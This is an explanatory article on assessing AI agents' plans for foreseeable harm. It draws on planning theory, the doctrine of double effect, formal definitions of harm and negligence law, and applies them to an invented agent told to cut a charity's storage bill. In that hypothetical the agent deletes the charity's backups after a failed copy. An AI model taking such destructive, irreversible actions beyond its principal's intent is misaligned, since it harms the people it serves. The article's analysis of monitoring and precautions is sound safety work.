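# Assessing the plans of AI agents for foreseeable harm

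## AI agents and the plans they act on

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. Its actions are mostly things a person could do at a computer, such as running a command, moving a file, sending a message or paying a bill. Many safety controls for AI assistants check these actions one at a time, blocking those that the rules forbid and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones.

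Asking whether each action is allowed works less well when an agent takes a long series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026 after trouble with a long-running model in internal use, adds a second question to "is this action allowed?", which is "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" To answer it, an assessor has to consider the agent's plan, meaning the steps it is set to take towards a goal, including those it has not yet specified. The usual worry is foreseeable harm, which is harm that a reasonably careful assessor, with the information available at the time, would expect or recognise as a real risk. Philosophers and courts have long asked similar questions about people's plans. An agent's plan is in one respect easier to study than most human plans, because the agent often writes it down and the software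 around it can record every step.

### How an agent runs

A run begins when a person gives the agent a goal. The software around the language model adds the goal and a description of the available tools to the model's context, which is the text the model processes before each response. The model then proposes a step, which is one action, such as running a command, sending a message or calling a tool. The software carries out the step and adds the result, such as a list of files or an error message, to the context. The model proposes the next step based on that result, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run uses up its budget. Developers can add a guardrail that checks proposed steps before the software carries them out, or a monitor that follows the run and raises an alarm.

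This loop does not require a plan. Developers often add one, either by writing it into the agent's standing instructions or by having the model draft it before the first step, but the loop does not enforce it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as only "advisory" because the model chooses each step from the current context, and the plan may lose influence as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulate after it.

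Some systems hold the agent to its plan more firmly than others. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements. A predefined plan is complete before the first step and stays fixed. A sequential plan allows the agent to revise the remaining steps after each result. In a hierarchical arrangement, one component divides the task into subgoals and hands them to others. In a search, the agent drafts several plans, carries out each of them and keeps the most promising result. These differences matter to anyone judging a plan in advance. A reviewer can read all of a predefined plan, but a sequential plan leaves some decisions until later. In a search, the agent also carries out the plans it ends up rejecting, which matters little in a simulated test but would have real effects on a live system.

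Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the timeline of a much longer run, in which the company's model, Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem over about eleven days. Long unattended work is also reaching ordinary offices. Claude Duet runs on its own cloud computer and can keep working after the user closes the app, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

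### The storage example

An invented case will make the terms concrete. A charity tells an agent to cut its data storage bill by 30% before Friday. The agent responds with a plan:

1. List all files.
2. Mark as unused those that nobody has read for 180 days.
3. Copy the marked files to a cheaper provider.
4. Delete the originals.
5. Report to the charity.

The charity's emergency backups are among the unread files, which is to be expected because people rarely open a backup until they have lost something else. The plan also has no instructions for what to do if the copying fails.

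### Stated plan, plan and trajectory

The five lines are the stated plan, the part that the agent has written down for others to read, but the full plan is larger. To carry out the third line, the agent has to pick a provider, open an account or use an existing one, choose an order for the files, and decide whether to compare each copy with its original. It may have already made some of these decisions without writing them down, and it may not have made the others yet. The charity's agent has a partial plan, which sets the goal and some of the steps but leaves other decisions for later.

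The trajectory is the record of the steps an agent has taken and the results it has observed so far in a run. On Thursday, it might consist of a file list, a set of marks, a half-finished copying job and an error message, with nothing about Friday. Unlike the stated plan, it contains what happened, including results the agent did not choose, such as a provider's server going down.

These three can differ, and two research groups have measured how often written plans and trajectories do. Oota and colleagues had three fairly small language models write plans, then passed each plan to an ordinary agent loop. The tasks came from four standard test sets covering simulated household chores, web browsing and software repair. A rule-based checker compared each trajectory with its plan. It counted the plan as followed only if every step it could score appeared in the stated order, with extra actions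 allowed in between. On three of the test sets, Oota and colleagues report that about 22% to 45% of runs followed the plan, although their detailed results also include a figure of 12% for one model on software repair. On the fourth, a web-browsing test, 42% to 68% of runs did.

Agents kept fewer of the longer plans intact. On the household chores, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, about the length of the charity's plan. They kept only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven steps, and almost none with more than seven.

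The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The criterion is strict, so a run that skipped one pointless step counts as a departure. The checker also agreed only loosely with human annotators on the household tasks. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. The two annotators agreed with each other hardly better, at 0.35, so apparently even careful readers can find it hard to tell whether a trajectory follows a plan. Still, the drop with length is large, and this noise seems unlikely to account for it.

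Software can force an agent to carry out the steps of its plan in order. Oota and colleagues did this by replacing the ordinary loop with programs that dispatched the steps one after another. However, on the household chores, agents with a predefined plan completed all of it within their budget on only 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. A run that stops partway is a minor nuisance in a simulated kitchen, but for the charity, the consequences would depend on where it stopped.

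Liu's group studied plans written by people. They examined 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program for repairing software faults, with four language models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Some models skipped reproducing the fault or began with it, and others ran tests that the plan did not include. Departures from the plan were not always mistakes. GPT-5 mini, for example, tended to skip reproduction on easier problems and to follow the plan more closely on harder ones.

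The researchers also deleted phases from the plan. When they removed the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and another model, Devstral-small, often reproduced the fault anyway, a habit Liu and colleagues attribute to training. So if a written plan omits a step, that is weak evidence that the agent will not take it. The models in this experiment are older, and newer models may follow instructions more closely. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced departures from it for one model and improved success rates for all four.

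How close a trajectory stays to its plan is also a different matter from whether it does harm. The score that Liu and colleagues use shows this well, though they designed it for software repair and make no claim about harm. It has three components, each at most 1:

- coverage, the share of planned phases that occur at all;
- order, the largest number of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan;
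- fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

A run that destroys the charity's files can score nearly the same as one that takes a sensible precaution. If the agent carrying out the storage plan deletes the originals before trying to copy them, all five phases occur and nothing extra does, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Four of the five phases are in sequence, so order is 4/5, and the score is (1 × 0.8 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.93. If the agent instead follows the plan exactly but pauses after the second step to ask the charity about its backups, coverage and order are 1, the extra phase lowers fidelity to 5/6, and the score is about 0.94.

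### What makes the plan hard to judge

The storage plan is incomplete. Most obviously, it has no instruction for a failed copy. It also leaves open whether deletion waits for all the copying to finish or follows file by file, and whether the agent tests each copy before removing the original. Two agents could write the same five lines, and one would check every copy while the other deleted the originals without checking, to meet the Friday deadline. Many gaps are harmless, such as the order in which the agent lists the folders, and a plan that settled everything beforehand would be slow to write and probably wrong by the second step. The assessor therefore cannot treat a gap as a fault in itself. But somebody has to decide what to assume about the gaps, and the harm in this case depends largely on how the agent fills them.

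The plan will also change. The agent writes it before seeing the file list, which may show that the plan won't work. Perhaps the unread files account for only a fifth of the bill, so moving them cannot save 30% and the agent has to find other savings. It might lower the threshold from 180 days to 90, which would include files that the charity still uses. Or it might find a folder with "backup" in its name and leave it alone, making the revised plan safer than the original. If an assessor approves the five lines on Monday, the agent may be following a different plan by Thursday. Waiting until Thursday gives the assessor a better view of what the agent is doing, but some of the files may be gone by then.

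The last difficulty is that a plan can cause harm even when no single step is harmful by itself. Listing files changes nothing, marks are easy to remove, and copying leaves the originals in place. Even deletion, the one step that cannot practically be undone, is routine when a file has a sound copy elsewhere. The loss happens when a rule in step 2 catches the backups, the copying job in step 3 fails, and the deletion in step 4 goes ahead anyway. OpenAI describes the same pattern in general terms, as a sequence of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome people would not have approved.

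Having the agent ask permission before a dangerous step does not remove this difficulty. International Business Times reported that Anthropic designed Claude Duet to ask before it deletes anything, and the charity's agent might do the same. At step 4, it would then ask the manager about deleting some unused files. To answer well, she would need to know what "unused" meant at step 2 and whether step 3 had worked.

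## What belongs to a plan that is only partly stated

The charity's five-line plan mentions neither backups nor failed copies, so an assessor who judges only those lines will miss most of the danger. But if she adds everything the agent might conceivably do, she can object to any plan. She needs a way to tell which unstated things belong to the plan. Philosophers have worked on much the same problem with human plans.

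### Bratman's planning theory

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory of partial plans in *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats an intention as a commitment that normally forms part of a larger plan, not just a combination of desires and beliefs. For example, a person may want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that it would be irrational for him to intend both.

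In Bratman's view, people need plans because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate their actions with other people and with what they will do later. His example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial, because he has settled on the flight but not on how to get to the airport. It is also hierarchical, because the trip to the airport is a smaller plan inside the plan to fly home. He must fill in the means in time to carry out the plan, a requirement he calls means-end coherence. The plan must also be consistent with itself and with his beliefs. He is meeting an old friend in the afternoon, so he cannot take the afternoon limousine. He can still take a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them on speed, convenience and cost.

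Plans also have to be stable, meaning people normally do not reconsider them. Reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other plans that depend on them. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can still afford them. If she thought again she might prefer the concert, but the gain might not be worth the trouble. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on a plan that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering it. He adds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and mostly rely on habit.

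A plan must be somewhat stable to be worth judging in advance, since an agent that started afresh at every step would have no plan to judge. But stability may also lead an agent to carry out a step after the reason for it has gone. The charity's agent does this if it deletes files that it failed to copy.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. One component proposes ways to complete the agent's partial plans. A filter removes options that conflict with plans the agent has already adopted, and another component weighs what remains. An override lets some conflicting options through so that the agent can reconsider a plan in an emergency. The design also separates adopted plans from a library of recipes, which are courses of action the agent knows about, and an assessor should do the same. A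 language model has probably learned many ways to wipe a storage account, but that doesn't mean an agent built on it plans to use one.

Most of today's agents lack these separate parts, and Liu's and Oota's groups found in experiments that agents often depart from their written plans. Bratman's requirements describe how a competent planner behaves. They help an assessor work out how a sensible agent would fill in the rest of a plan, but she still has to check whether the agent she is assessing does so.

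### What the charity's plan leaves unstated

The gaps in the storage plan are of four kinds, and they do not all belong to the plan in the same way.

The agent still has to choose some of its means, including which provider to use and whether to check the copies. The assessor can rule out choices that conflict with the rest of the plan, such as a provider whose prices would make a 30% saving impossible. Deleting files without checking the copies doesn't conflict with anything in the plan, so the assessor should treat it as one way the agent may carry out the plan, unless the agent's standing instructions forbid it.

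**Assumptions.** The plan is safe only if nobody needs the unread files or if the copies are sound. These are beliefs the plan relies on, not steps in it. Under Bratman's consistency requirement, an agent should be able to carry out its plan if its beliefs are true. The assessor can recover an assumption by asking what would have to be true for a step to work. The second step, for example, picks out unused files only if "unread for 180 days" means "unused". Anyone who has kept a backup can see that it doesn't, because a backup can go unread that long and still be needed.

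**Responses to obstacles.** The agent may have no policy for a failed copy, written or unwritten. The assessor then has to predict what the agent will do, and the text of the plan will not help her much. The agent's habits are a better guide, as they are with people and as they were with the models that kept reproducing faults after Liu's group dropped that phase. She would learn more from how this agent reacted to failed copies in earlier runs than from rereading the five lines.

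**Side effects** are results of the agent's steps that do nothing to achieve its goal. If the agent moves so many files that the charity's network slows down for a day, the slowdown is a side effect, even if the agent expected it. In Bratman's theory, an agent doesn't intend the side effects it expects, so they aren't part of its plan. An assessor still has to count them as results of the plan. Whether she should judge them more leniently than harms the agent uses as a means is a much older question.

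### Double effect and the two bombers

According to the principle of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan gave a standard modern version in 1949, with four conditions:

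1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

The fourth condition prevents the principle from excusing every unintended harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a potentially lethal dose of opiates just because she doesn't intend the patient's death. Michael Walzer would add that people must reduce the harm they foresee, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

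Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes a well-known pair of cases from Bratman's 1987 book. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

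Bratman explains the difference by what an intention does in a person's thinking and conduct. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles he gives it: an intention presents a problem to solve, it screens out other intentions, and the agent tracks whether it is succeeding. An assessor can turn these roles into three questions about any result:

- *Does the agent reason about how to secure it?* Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. Strategic Bomber has no such problem.
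- *Does the agent rule out options that conflict with it?* If a troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to avoid that movement. Strategic Bomber can go ahead with it.
- *Does the agent adjust its conduct to bring it about?* If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target. Strategic Bomber still bombs the plant.

The answers describe the plan being assessed and reveal little about the agent's character. Di Nucci notes that Bratman later allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Similarly, an AI agent that loses some backups as a side effect in one run might destroy them as a means in another, if that were the only way to reach its goal.

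Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology, and noted that one can accept the distinction without giving it so much moral weight. Others deny that an agent's intention affects permissibility at all. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection about a dying patient in severe pain. If a lethal dose of morphine is otherwise justified, it seems absurd that the patient must go on suffering because the only available doctor would give it with the wrong intention.

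William FitzPatrick tests the justification for an act rather than the actual agent's intentions. He asks whether a good agent could act on that justification without intending harm as a means. This test would suit AI agents, whose actual intentions are hard to establish. Frugé replies that a bad intention could often produce the same act, and sees no reason why the possible good intention should determine whether the act is permissible. This objection is weaker against an assessor who starts from one particular justification than against a rule that covers every intention someone might have had.

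### Applying the test to an AI agent

An assessor can answer Bratman's three questions by watching what an agent does, without deciding whether it has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a similar but more exact test. By this test, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

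In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to receive the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still have his reason to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

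*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies the idea to language models. In its example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If the model changes its advice when told that an ambulance is already coming, by this test it intended him to call one.

A tester could run the charity's agent in a copy of the storage system where another program has already destroyed the backups. An agent whose goal was to destroy them would have nothing left to do. If the agent carries on until the bill is 30% lower, destroying the backups was not its goal. The tester could also move the backups out of reach during a run. An agent that looks for them may only be pursuing the saving, so the tester should offer an equal saving elsewhere and see whether the agent stops searching.

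Such tests have limits. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches one based on the agent's own picture of the world, but only for an agent that keeps choosing the best action when its circumstances change and adapts only to do better by its goals. Real agents make mistakes, so one run is weak evidence. Some legal definitions also require more than behaviour. Antony Duff's, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses, requires a person to want the result, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper suggests that a reward could stand in for wanting, but that it is doubtful whether a system with no model of its surroundings can believe anything about them.

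The law may also hold people responsible for results they did not aim at. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance. He does not directly intend to kill the passengers, but their deaths are so likely that the law treats him as intending them "obliquely". An assessor should therefore record near-certain side effects alongside the plan, even though they are not part of it on Bratman's account.

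### The closeness problem

One can often describe an intention so narrowly that the description leaves out the harm. Jonathan Bennett argued that even a terror bomber need not intend to kill anyone, because his plan works as long as the civilians look dead until the enemy surrenders. Delaney (2006) answers in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* that this bomber makes them look dead by killing them, so the killing is still one of his means.

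Delaney finds a case from Mark Johnston harder. Enemy commanders sit in a fortress and can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The explosions will make them surrender whether or not anyone dies. Yet it seems perverse to say that someone who explodes nuclear weapons over civilians does not intend to kill them. This is the closeness problem. Some effects seem too close to the means for an agent to intend the means without the effect, but nobody has a precise measure of how close is too close.

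Delaney follows Philippa Foot in relying on a rough sense of closeness, which he admits is vague. He also warns against "backsolving", where someone first decides which acts are permissible and then classifies their effects as intended or merely foreseen to match. This danger is real, since research by Joshua Knobe indicates that people's moral judgements influence what they describe as intentional.

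The charity's case raises the same problem. Its agent deletes files because nobody has read them for 180 days, and whether they are emergency backups plays no part in its reasoning. It would have deleted old newsletters too. By the functional test, the agent intends to delete unread files and does not intend to delete backups, even if it saw a folder named "backup" and ignored the name.

### Pruss on accomplishment

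The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, starts from a similar case. A rich man promises to save a million lives if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. It turns out to be the zookeeper, and you shoot him. Pruss accepts that you intended to kill a mammal and not a human, because the victim's being human explains nothing about what you did, even if you knew it. He concludes that the principle of double effect should be about what people accomplish instead of what they intend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

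1. Everyone who acts has an action plan, which contains the ends and whatever the person means to accomplish for their sake. The plan can be more or less detailed and need not be explicit.
2. The plan determines what counts as full success. If you mean to eat a bologna sandwich and eat a salami one by mistake, you have fed yourself, but your action has not fully succeeded.
3. A plan usually specifies a kind of thing, such as "the first mammal", and the world supplies a particular one. Whatever actually fulfils the plan is what the person accomplishes.
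4. Accomplishments do not depend on how anyone describes them. The death of the mammal was the death of the zookeeper, so whoever accomplished one accomplished the other.
5. Effects that go beyond the plan are not accomplishments, even if the person foresees them, because the plan would have succeeded just as well without them.
6. An act is therefore intrinsically wrong because of a basic evil, meaning something bad in itself, if and only if the person accomplishes that evil.

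Pruss applies this to open-ended orders. A chief executive tells a subordinate to do "whatever it takes" to win a contract, and means it literally. The subordinate bombs a competitor's offices and wins the contract. The chief executive's plan was to start some process that would win the contract, and the bombing was that process, so she accomplished the bombing even if she never expected it. Pruss holds that she would not have *intended* the bombing even if she had known about it, provided she did not care how the subordinate got the result.

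The account still separates the two bombers. The explosion at the munitions plant causes the children's deaths, and a cause is a different event from its effect, so Strategic Bomber accomplishes the explosion but not the deaths. The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Pruss when someone throws a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The plan depends on the bystander's body absorbing the impact, which causes the death, so the thrower does not accomplish the death either. Pruss therefore adds that it is typically wrong to accomplish grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. He also leaves open how to tell one accomplishment from another, although the fourth step depends on it.

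### How much an open-ended order covers

Suppose the chief executive gives the same order in two branches of her company. One subordinate works all night on a better bid, and the other bombs the rival. On Pruss's account, she accomplished a bombing only in the second case, although she said and thought the same things both times, and it doesn't matter how improbable the bombing was. This seems to make her answerable for whatever methods her subordinates happen to think of.

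The account has limits. If the subordinate hits a pedestrian while driving to the client, the chief executive has not accomplished the injury, because it does nothing to win the contract. The same reasoning gives an odd result if a night guard dies in the bombing. The explosion killed him, but the company would have won the contract without his death, so she accomplished the bombing but not the death. Pruss could still condemn the order because the harm was out of proportion to the benefit, or because it endangered the guard.

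Pruss avoids blaming people too much mainly by separating wrongness from culpability. In his example, Fred pumps chlorine gas under a neighbour's door to kill what he thinks is a noisy rat, and kills the neighbour. If Fred's mistake was not his fault, Pruss says, he did something wrong but is not culpable for killing her, though he may be culpable for recklessly endangering life. Similarly, a chief executive with a very poor imagination may be less culpable for the bombing. For Pruss, she brought it about intentionally only if she believed that something of the kind might be part of how her order succeeded.

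This largely answers the complaint that she would get too much blame. It less clearly answers the complaint about responsibility, because Pruss says that she remains responsible even if her culpability is in doubt, and he does not explain what that responsibility involves. She might owe the competitor compensation, or only an apology. Holding her responsible still seems acceptable if she meant the order literally, since someone who agrees in advance to any means has little ground to disown the one her subordinate chose. It would be too harsh for most everyday orders, because people often say "whatever it takes" without meaning to include bombs, and their plans contain limits that they leave unstated.

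Nobody knows what an order will accomplish until someone carries it out, but a reviewer can ask beforehand which outcomes would count as success under it. If destroying the backups would count, for example, the order needs another sentence to rule that out.

### Who answers for the lost backups

Suppose the copying fails, the agent deletes the originals anyway, and the bill falls by 30%. The manager told the agent to cut the bill before Friday and left the means open. But an employee given that instruction would assume he had to keep the data the charity needs, and the manager would not call it a success if he destroyed the backups. That limit was part of her plan although she never stated it. On Pruss's account, her plan therefore succeeded only in part, much as with the wrong sandwich, and she did not accomplish the loss of the backups. If she had told the agent to cut the bill by any means,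 and meant it, she would have accomplished their destruction, because deleting the backups helped to reduce the bill and deleting the last copy of a file is the same event as destroying it.

The agent's own plan is harder to interpret. "Delete the originals" could mean "delete the files that now have a copy elsewhere", and deleting an uncopied file would not fulfil that plan. It could also mean "delete everything marked in step 2", which would include the backups whether or not the copying worked. The broader reading is more plausible if the trajectory shows that the agent had the error message from the failed copy in its context and deleted the files anyway.

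Neither reading is enough to show that anyone acted wrongly. Pruss's principle concerns things that are bad in themselves, such as a death, whereas losing a backup is bad because of what the charity can no longer recover. His account helps to decide whose plan the loss belongs to, but blame has to be based on something else, such as carelessness.

The agent's developer may have carelessly let it delete files without a verified copy, and the manager may have carelessly failed to mention backups she knew about. In Pruss's example, the subordinate who planted the bomb is a person and can be blamed for it. If the charity's agent cannot be blamed in that way, the share of blame a human subordinate would bear does not automatically pass to the manager. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she should have expected an agent to treat an unread backup as an unused file.

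## When a harm counts as foreseeable

An assessor has to decide whether the plan harmed the charity at all before asking what the manager should have expected. That is harder than it looks because the agent did cut the bill.

### Worse off than what?

On the most widely accepted definition, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. For a plan, "without it" can mean several things, so the assessor has to choose a baseline, an alternative course of events to compare with the plan's results.

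Suppose the charity pays £10,000 a year for storage, and the files that the agent marks as unused account for £4,000 of that. The cheaper provider charges a flat £1,000, so moving the files saves £3,000, the 30% that the manager asked for. Everything copies correctly except the backup folder. The agent deletes all the originals anyway, and the charity spends £2,000 rebuilding its backups, which leaves it £1,000 better off over the year.

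| Baseline | Charity's gain under the baseline | The plan's result by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | £0 | £1,000 better |
| The agent follows the plan but does not delete the backup folder, which costs £500 to keep | £2,500 | £1,500 worse |
| A competent person retries the failed copy before deleting anything | £3,000 | £2,000 worse |

So the plan benefited the charity compared with doing nothing, but harmed it on the other two comparisons. The result of removing a step also depends on what the assessor treats as one step. If she removes the whole fourth line of the plan, the charity keeps every original, pays both providers and loses £1,000. Deleting originals then looks like a £2,000 benefit.

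Comparing the agent with a competent person sets a demanding baseline. If an expert could have saved 35%, an agent that safely saved 30% would count as having harmed the charity by 5 percentage points, which seems wrong because the agent only failed to provide a further benefit. The comparison is fairer for the backups, because anyone who takes charge of another person's files has a duty to take reasonable care of them. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to use the agent, and removing single steps helps a reviewer find which step to change. The reviewer should choose the baseline before working out the verdict, because otherwise she can choose one that gives almost any verdict she likes.

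### Two formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. Let a be the action taken, ā the default action that serves as the baseline, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. With a finite number of outcomes, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

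The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have had. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and the "max" leaves out cases where the default would have been no better. If we measure utility in money and take a competent person's conduct as the default, h for the charity is £3,000 − £1,000 = £2,000. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes, and an assessor can estimate it before anyone acts.

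The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A dangerous drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The drugs have the same survival rate, 80%, but differ in expected harm. The mild drug's expected harm is 0 because it kills nobody who would have lived untreated. The dangerous drug's is 0.1 because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it. Similarly, two storage agents might leave equally many customers with intact files, even though one of them destroyed files that had never been at risk.

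Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. It is roughly how well off the person could expect to be in the circumstances. An action harms her if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse.

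Both groups wanted to handle pre-emption, where one cause produces a loss before another can. In an example Beckers and his colleagues take from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the simple comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and his colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack, he would then have lived, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The charity's case would be similar if an old clean-up program had been due to erase the backups an hour after the agent did. Richens and colleagues would get the same result by measuring only the agent's direct effect on the files and ignoring its effect on the clean-up program.

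Each group has a good objection to the other. A doctor who follows the guidelines may give a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers's group points out that if following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm. Richens's group replies that the question calls for a different default, no treatment. Richens's group offers its own counterexample, in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because no rescue takes place. Beckers's method allows the assessor to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and then to conclude that the officer harmed a soldier he could not have saved.

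Neither definition specifies which default the assessor should use, and both groups regard this as an advantage. The options she considers matter as much as the default. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle within eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, since he would have suffered worse. Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If an alert is included among the options and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. An agent's developer could likewise make a plan look harmless by omitting "ask the user" from the alternatives.

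### Who should have expected it

A harm can be foreseeable in three senses. The agent may have predicted it, the agent may have had enough information to predict it, or a reasonable person in its position would have predicted it. Suppose the agent's notes never mention backups, but the file list it has read includes a folder called "backup". The agent apparently did not predict the loss of the backups, though it had enough information to. If the folder had been called "archive7", the agent could have told little from the list. A reasonable office worker might still have expected some of the unread files to be backups, and checked.

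The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes a similar distinction between what someone ought to do given the facts, given her beliefs, and given her evidence. It uses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90, and drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0. Jill ought to prescribe drug A, although she knows that it is not the best drug.

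If Jill prescribes drug B and the patient recovers, she still acted wrongly given her evidence. An agent that deletes unverified copies and loses nothing was lucky in the same way, so an assessor should judge its plan by what the evidence supported at the time. The agent's actual predictions matter more for deciding whether it intended a result.

### The kind of harm

Liability for negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and courts have had to decide how precise that foresight must be. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship of that name had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the people responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. On appeal, the Privy Council ruled that the kind of damage must be foreseeable,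 so they were not liable for the fire, even though it was foreseeable that oil would foul the wharf.

A harm can be foreseeable even if the exact way it happens is not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, and the House of Lords allowed his claim. Losing data that somebody needs is just as obvious a danger of deleting files in bulk, so a loss caused by the charity's agent would count as foreseeable even if the copying failed in some unusual way.

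It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. Abungu (2026) observes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that injured people will describe the risk from an AI agent in general terms, while developers will stress how novel the particular chain of events was. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch favour the general description. Matthew van der Merwe and his co-authors think it is unclear what courts will do, so judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

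American courts may consider foreseeability when they ask whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether he breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. Abungu wants them to accept as a general rule, at the duty stage, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would still examine the facts in detail at the other two stages, which limits liability for freak accidents. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the charity.

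Abungu justifies it by arguing that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose performance over interpretability. This argument is only partly convincing, because nobody has shown how to build an equally capable agent whose behaviour is easy to predict. For some products, the developer may only have been able to choose whether to release the agent. But releasing it is still a choice, and a developer who knows that an agent is unpredictable should expect it to do something unexpected.

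### When a precaution is worth its cost

Almost any plan carries some foreseeable risk, so courts also need a test for how much care to require. Judge Learned Hand proposed one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Under his test, a person must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

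The assessor has to compare the cost of each precaution with the further loss it prevents. Suppose that one copying job in twenty fails to copy the backups, and rebuilding them costs £2,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × £2,000, or £100. Comparing every copy with its original costs £20 in computing time and catches nine failures in ten, which saves £90 on average, so the agent should do it. The charity could also pay an employee £60 to open the copied files. That would be worthwhile if it were the only check and caught nearly every failure. But after the automatic comparison, the remaining expected loss is only £10, so the employee's check would cost more than it could save.

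The formula is easy to calculate, but its inputs are often hard to estimate. For a new kind of agent, P may be little better than a guess, and some losses have no agreed price. The formula also gives equal weight to a pound saved by the agent's user and a pound lost by a stranger, which many people would reject. It is most useful when one side is much larger than the other, such as when a cheap check could prevent a large loss.

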